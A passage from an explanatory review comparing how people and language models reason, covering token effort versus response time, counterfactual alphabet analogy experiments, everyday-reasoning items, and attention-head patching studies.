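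Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may miss cues in the spelling because of how they split words into tokens. GPT-4o, for example, splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", an Italian ending that means "small", but it splits "silargloipe" into four pieces that give no such clue. If the models can't use the cues that make an item easy or hard for people, there is little reason to expect their effort to follow human difficulty. A match in effort therefore seems to depend on whether the items make similar demands on people and models.

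### The same average effort, spent differently

Two solvers can find the same problems hard but give up at different points. In the invented example below, people and two models each solve the easy item 80 percent of the time, the medium one 60 percent and the hard one 40 percent. Each cell gives the average effort on successful attempts, then on failed ones.

| Item | Humans, seconds | Model A, tokens | Model B, tokens |
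|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22 / 12 | 1,100 / 600 | 900 / 1,400 |
| Medium | 50 / 25 | 2,500 / 1,250 | 1,600 / 2,600 |
| Hard | 110 / 60 | 5,500 / 3,000 | 3,100 / 4,600 |

People average 20, 40 and 80 seconds on the three items. The average for the easy item is 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 = 20 seconds. Both models average 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens on the same items, so the correlation between each model's effort and people's is exactly 1.

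On the same item, people and model A spend less time or effort on failed attempts than on successful ones, as they would if they gave up when stuck. Model B spends more on failed attempts, as it would if it kept searching until it found an answer or had no approaches left to try.

The correlation may arise because harder problems require more work from any solver. People and the model may also follow similar rules for when to continue and when to stop. Both explanations predict the correlation across items, so it can't favor either. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same item holds difficulty constant and shows differences in how solvers spend their effort. Model A's results are consistent with both explanations, while model B's results contradict the second.

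Wang analyzed data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On ARC, the token counts of five reasoning models had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 with human response times across puzzles. The table shows, separately for people and models, how much longer or shorter successful attempts were than failed attempts at the same item.

| Task | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
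| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC, people and models resemble the humans and model B in the example. The differences go in the same direction on intuitive reasoning, although the human difference could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models. Analyzing the two groups together on the items they shared reversed the direction for the models, but each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to determine which direction is correct.

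On the same ARC puzzle, people spend longer on successful attempts than on failed ones. This difference is easy to miss in the raw data, where successes and failures take about equally long. People solve easy puzzles more often and faster, which roughly cancels out the difference.

Some of the time difference between people's successful and failed attempts comes from drawing the answer. Adjusting for the number of edits to the grid cut the difference by about half. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people apparently gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than their successful attempts of similar length.

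Wang's data can't show how any single solver decides when to stop. The release contains one scored attempt per model for each item, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, not between repeated runs of one model. The human attempts have no participant identifiers, so they can't be grouped by person. Patient people may both take longer and succeed more often, which would link time with success even if nobody gives up sooner on a puzzle that is going badly. The four models with the most data solved only 12 percent of their ARC puzzles, so the pattern may differ in stronger models.

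The correlations found by de Varda and colleagues, the arithmetic comparisons and Davidson's experiment are therefore evidence that some problems take more work for both people and reasoning models. Only Wang's comparison directly addresses how people and models spend their effort once a problem proves hard, and it suggests that they differ on ARC. A firmer answer would need many runs of each model on the same items, and human records that show which attempts came from the same person.

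## Changing the items or the system and predicting the result

Test items usually differ in several ways at once, so many explanations can fit a correlation between difficulty profiles. An experiment that changes one thing about an item and leaves the rest alone rules out most of them. Anyone who claims to know how a solver works should be able to predict which changes will make an item harder, by roughly how much, and for which solvers.

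For example, changing 52 + 31 to 52 + 39 adds a carry but keeps the same number of digits. This should cause more errors in people who add column by column, but not in a program that looks up stored totals.

### Measuring the effect of a change

Suppose researchers alter a set of items, and accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent for people and from 80 to 45 percent for a model. These are drops of 0.234 logits for people and 1.587 for the model, so the model's drop is 1.35 logits larger. With 300 independent answers from each group to each version, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from about 0.8 to 1.9.

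Logits matter here because people and models often start from different levels. If people had started at 98 percent, the same four-point drop would have been 1.14 logits, and most of the difference between them and the model would have disappeared.

The 1.35 logits show that the change affects the model more than it affects people, but not why. The new version may contain an unintended obstacle, such as a format the model reads badly. A second change that also makes the items look unfamiliar but keeps the critical step the same can help researchers check for this.

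*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* changed the Digit Matrices in two ways. When the missing cell could be anywhere in the grid, instead of always at the bottom right, people's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 percent, while GPT-4's fell from 81 to 48 percent. On the logit scale, people gained 0.29 and GPT-4 lost 1.54. Replacing the digits with other symbols barely changed accuracy for either, although that version left out puzzles in which digits rise or fall.

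An unfamiliar appearance is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's drop. GPT-4 also correctly located the missing cell in a simple grid, whichever of the nine positions it was in. Perhaps GPT-4 did better at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in one, because language models generate text from beginning to end. If so, its accuracy should fall further the earlier the gap comes, which researchers could test.

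### The dispute over altered alphabets

The best-known experiments of this kind use letter-string puzzles, on which Webb, Holyoak and Lu had found that GPT-3 outperformed students. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) provided the prediction to test, which is that changing a task's usual conditions should hurt a solver whose procedure depends on them but make little difference to one with a general procedure. Hodel and West applied this to the letter strings in *Response* (2023), using shuffled alphabets and larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did poorly on both.

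Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, made the changes more systematic. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. For example, if e and m trade places, replacing the last letter of "a b c d" with the next letter in the new order gives "a b c m", and the same change turns "i j k l" into "i j k e".

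Across all the alphabets, 134 people averaged 75 percent correct, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3, 45 for GPT-4 and 35 for GPT-3.5. These averages include the ordinary alphabet, so the gaps don't measure the effect of changing the alphabet. The trend across alphabets is better evidence, since people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with reordered letters and even worse with symbols.

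People and models also made different errors. Lewis and Mitchell sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand and found that 39 percent of people's errors followed a different but defensible rule, such as putting e at the end of any string because "a b c d" became "a b c e". The same was true of 22 percent of GPT-4's errors and 6 percent of GPT-3's. About a third of each model's errors applied a rule that contradicted the example, compared with 15 percent of people's.

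The contrast is clear only on simple problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* added complications, such as extra letters to ignore, and people's average accuracy fell to between 26 and 36 percent. On the hardest problems, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet, so an unfamiliar one could not lower accuracy much further.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that an altered alphabet adds a second task, because a solver has to work out where letters stand in an unfamiliar list to see what changed in the example. Language models of the time counted badly. When asked how far apart two letters were, with a distance of at most two places in either direction, GPT-4 was right 10.8 percent of the time.

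To test this explanation, the researchers changed the system instead of the items. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 percent of the altered problems. A version that could write and run code used it to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. When told not to run code, that version solved 22.5 percent.

This is strong evidence that finding positions caused most of GPT-4's failures, because help with that step largely removed them. It doesn't show that GPT-4 then solved the problems as people do. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't write code to count letters. Finding positions may be hard for people too. The 2024 preprint of *Evidence from counterfactual tasks* reports that two-place steps were harder than one-place steps for both people and GPT-4.

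Counting explains the results from Lewis and Mitchell less completely. In their reordered alphabets, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99 percent of the time and the previous one at least 93 percent of the time. But it may still have failed to notice that one letter followed another unless asked.

### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave short letter-string problems to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models, with about 55 runs per model. All of them got five problems in each of three alphabets: Latin, Greek and an invented list of symbols.

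| Solvers | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change from Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | +0.10 logits |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | +0.22 logits |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | −0.91 logits |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | −1.81 logits |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | −2.22 logits |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | −2.32 logits |

A difficulty profile would not have shown that GPT-4o depended on a familiar alphabet while the children did not. Averaged over the three alphabets, children solved the five problems 85, 75, 52, 76 and 38 percent of the time, and GPT-4o solved them 92, 73, 45, 78 and 39 percent. The two lists correlate at 0.98, although five problems are very few.

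Stevenson and colleagues also checked whether the models could find letters in a list. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, but its analogies still got worse. All four models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, but they had trouble with rules that depended on the order of the symbols.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, so they couldn't work through a problem in steps. They also received the names of the Greek letters, such as "alpha", while people saw the letters themselves.

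The two sides' results are compatible. The results with altered alphabets show that these models' success depended on familiar material in a way that people's did not. The experiment with code suggests that GPT-4 struggled mainly to find positions, not to apply a relation from one string to another.

### Results for 2026 models

All the models in this dispute are now old. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on 1,200 problems each, using the scrambled alphabet from the 2025 reply. Half used neighboring letters, and half used letters two places apart.

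| Model | Neighboring letters | Two places apart | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% | 1.8 | 1.18 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 5.2 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | 4.7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | 29.2 | 1.22 |

People in the earlier study solved 51.5 percent of the problems with two-place steps, and four of the five models scored higher, so an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer a general barrier for language models.

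GPT-5.4's and GLM-5.3's drops are almost the same in logits, although Long and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's as small and GLM-5.3's as the largest. GPT-5.4's drop is this large in logits because its errors roughly tripled, from 5 to 16. With so few errors, its drop could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2 logits.

The study did not include the ordinary alphabet or any new human participants, so it can't show how much the scrambled alphabet lowers these models' accuracy, or whether the change affects them as it affects people. High accuracy also doesn't show how the models solve the problems. GPT-5.4 might convert letters to positions, as GPT-4 did with code.

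Other changes can reveal differences between people and a model with similar scores. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, paired words with strings of letters. If "square" goes with "C C C", "rectangle" with "c c c" and "circle" with "C C", then "oval" should go with "c c". The best models matched people on the basic problems. But shuffling the rows, or adding an irrelevant one such as "pillow" with "A P", affected the models more than it affected people.

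Musker and colleagues conclude that language models may offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy, meaning one way a system could do the task. They think the models are unlikely to show how people actually do it.

### One-word changes in everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) base a stronger claim on the opposite result, in which a change affects people and models alike. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, they argue that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. Their 433 items describe simple events and offer two ways to fill a blank. In one item, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. Moving the soup to the table changes one word and makes "colder" the right answer, but people and models still tended to choose "warmer".

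Even words that shouldn't matter had large effects. When coffee was on the table, 79 percent of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew. If people applied a general model of how stoves heat things, the two items should be about equally hard.

The main comparison covered 142 people and 46 models. People got 71 percent of the items right, and Gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them most closely, got 61 percent. Gemma's results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across 22 averages, one for each combination of 11 categories and two ways of asking. This correlation may overstate the similarity, because averaging hides disagreement about single items and Gemma was the best match of the 46 models.

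Agreement on single items was weaker. Among items in the same category that were asked the same way, human accuracy was about 2.7 percentage points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in a model's preference for the right answer, on average across 42 models. Controlling for common word sequences and the text's predictability under GPT-2 lowered this only to 2.6 points.

Another set has 96 items, made by putting 16 different objects into each of six short stories. Across these items, Gemma's results correlated with people's at 0.40. Some of that correlation could come from differences between the stories, so the correlation within each story would be a better measure of whether the same objects mislead people and Gemma.

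Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people and models both respond to the whole content of a situation and seldom apply an abstract rule to it. They call this pattern matching. Three other explanations could account for at least some of the same results.

**Features of the items** could make them difficult for any reader. Some have more than one reasonable answer. In one, a full wine glass on a table falls over, and the solver must decide whether the wine spills on the table or the floor. In another, Ali throws a nearby bowling ball, and the answer marked correct is that the ball is still close to Ali, which only about 10 percent of people chose. At least one answer marked correct appears to be wrong. A painting is on Ali's left and someone moves it left, but the marked answer is that it ends up on Ali's right. Judges who don't know the results could rate how clear each answer is, and the researchers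 could then repeat the analysis without the doubtful items.

People and models could also reach the same answers through a shortcut, word association. Stew is associated with "warmer" and a glass with "breaks", whatever happens in the story. The two controls for wording don't measure such links directly. Researchers could remove the middle of each story and ask people and models to complete only "The stew gets …". If the answers barely changed, association would explain most of the agreement. Studdiford and Lupyan could accept this as a form of pattern matching, but that claim would be narrower than one about shared causal reasoning.

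**Shared text** is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Writers seldom mention a stove that has nothing to do with the stew, so a reader may sensibly assume that Ali is heating the stew. Models learn from human writing and could reproduce that assumption without reaching it the way people do. The match would then come partly from human data, as with Centaur. Using stories about invented objects would reduce this problem, because people and models would learn the objects' properties only during the experiment.

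Stronger models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent of the items right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, partly by avoiding common human errors. Any mechanism shared with people may therefore exist in only some language models.

### Transplanting and disabling parts of a model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it works. Many of these experiments target *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Researchers can disable a head by setting its output to zero. They can also replace its activity on one problem with its activity from another, which they call *patching*.

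Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B follows two rules in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In an ABA sequence the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. Given two complete examples of random words, the model finished a third sequence correctly 95 percent of the time.

The key experiment used pairs of problems like these:

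| Problem | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dog, pen, dog | cup, sun, cup | tree, ink, … | tree |
| ABB | pen, dog, dog | sun, cup, cup | ink, tree, … | tree |

Both problems have the answer "tree", but they follow different rules. Suppose a researcher copies a head's activity from the ABB problem into the ABA problem. If the head carries the word "tree", the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the answer should shift toward "ink". The researchers found heads whose copied activity caused this shift.

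The researchers propose that the model works in three steps. Heads in early layers replace each word with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Later heads find the word that has that role in the current example. Based on experiments that disabled these heads, the researchers report that the model needs them for the task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) used patching to find three heads of the first type in another model.

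This is much better evidence about the model than its accuracy alone, because changing a specific part changed the answer in the predicted direction. But it covers only rules about repetition. It may help explain why the models tested by Stevenson and colleagues could repeat a symbol in any alphabet but often failed to find the next one. A model can recognize a repetition just by detecting that two symbols are the same, but it needs to know the alphabet's order to find the next symbol. If so, disabling the early heads should impair repetition in every alphabet but leave a model's ability to name the next letter largely intact.

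Studdiford and Lupyan used similar methods to find which attention heads made models resemble people. For each item, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and the right answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South", and three that changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". They then patched activity from each version into the original and identified some heads that responded mainly to relations and others that responded mainly to content.

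Disabling the content heads lowered Gemma's correlation with people far more than disabling randomly chosen heads did, while disabling the relation heads lowered it less. The advantage of the content heads held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models generalize in humanlike ways "because they are pattern matching, rather than in spite of it".

The experiment supports a claim about the models, though part of the result was predictable. In the set with 16 objects per story, items from the same story differ only in the object. Disabling the heads that respond to objects will therefore even out a model's performance on those items and weaken any correlation with people's performance within a story. Across the 15 models, disabling content heads also reduced accuracy more than disabling the others, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage to the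 models.

The results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. Random words have no useful associations, so a model must follow the rule, whereas associations usually help in everyday stories. A model could contain both kinds of mechanism and rely on each more in some tasks than in others, as people might.

### Finding a matching change for people

None of these experiments interfered with a process in people, so they can't show that people use the same steps. Psychologists have used ABA and ABB sequences to argue that people process symbols, but the fact that people follow the rule doesn't show how they do it.

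Researchers can make one process harder for people, although they can't switch off part of a healthy brain as they can an attention head in a model. For example, people could hold a string of digits in memory while they solve the items. This should interfere more with keeping track of which word has which role than with recalling a familiar pair of words, such as "salt" and "pepper".

Suppose the two experiments gave these results:

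| Change | Repetition rules | Familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the early heads in a model | 90% to 60% (1.79 logits) | 90% to 88% (0.20 logits) |
| Giving people digits to remember | 85% to 70% (0.89 logits) | 85% to 83% (0.15 logits) |

The change would be selective in both cases, even though people and the model had each found the two kinds of item equally easy beforehand. A general loss of attention in people or general damage to the model would not explain this. The result would support the idea that both keep track of roles, although they could do so in different ways.

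If remembering digits instead impaired performance equally on both kinds of item, the result would be inconclusive. People might not track roles as the model does, or the memory task might interfere with something else, such as reading. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by first checking whether the memory task disrupts role tracking in a simpler test, such as recalling who did what to whom in a sentence.
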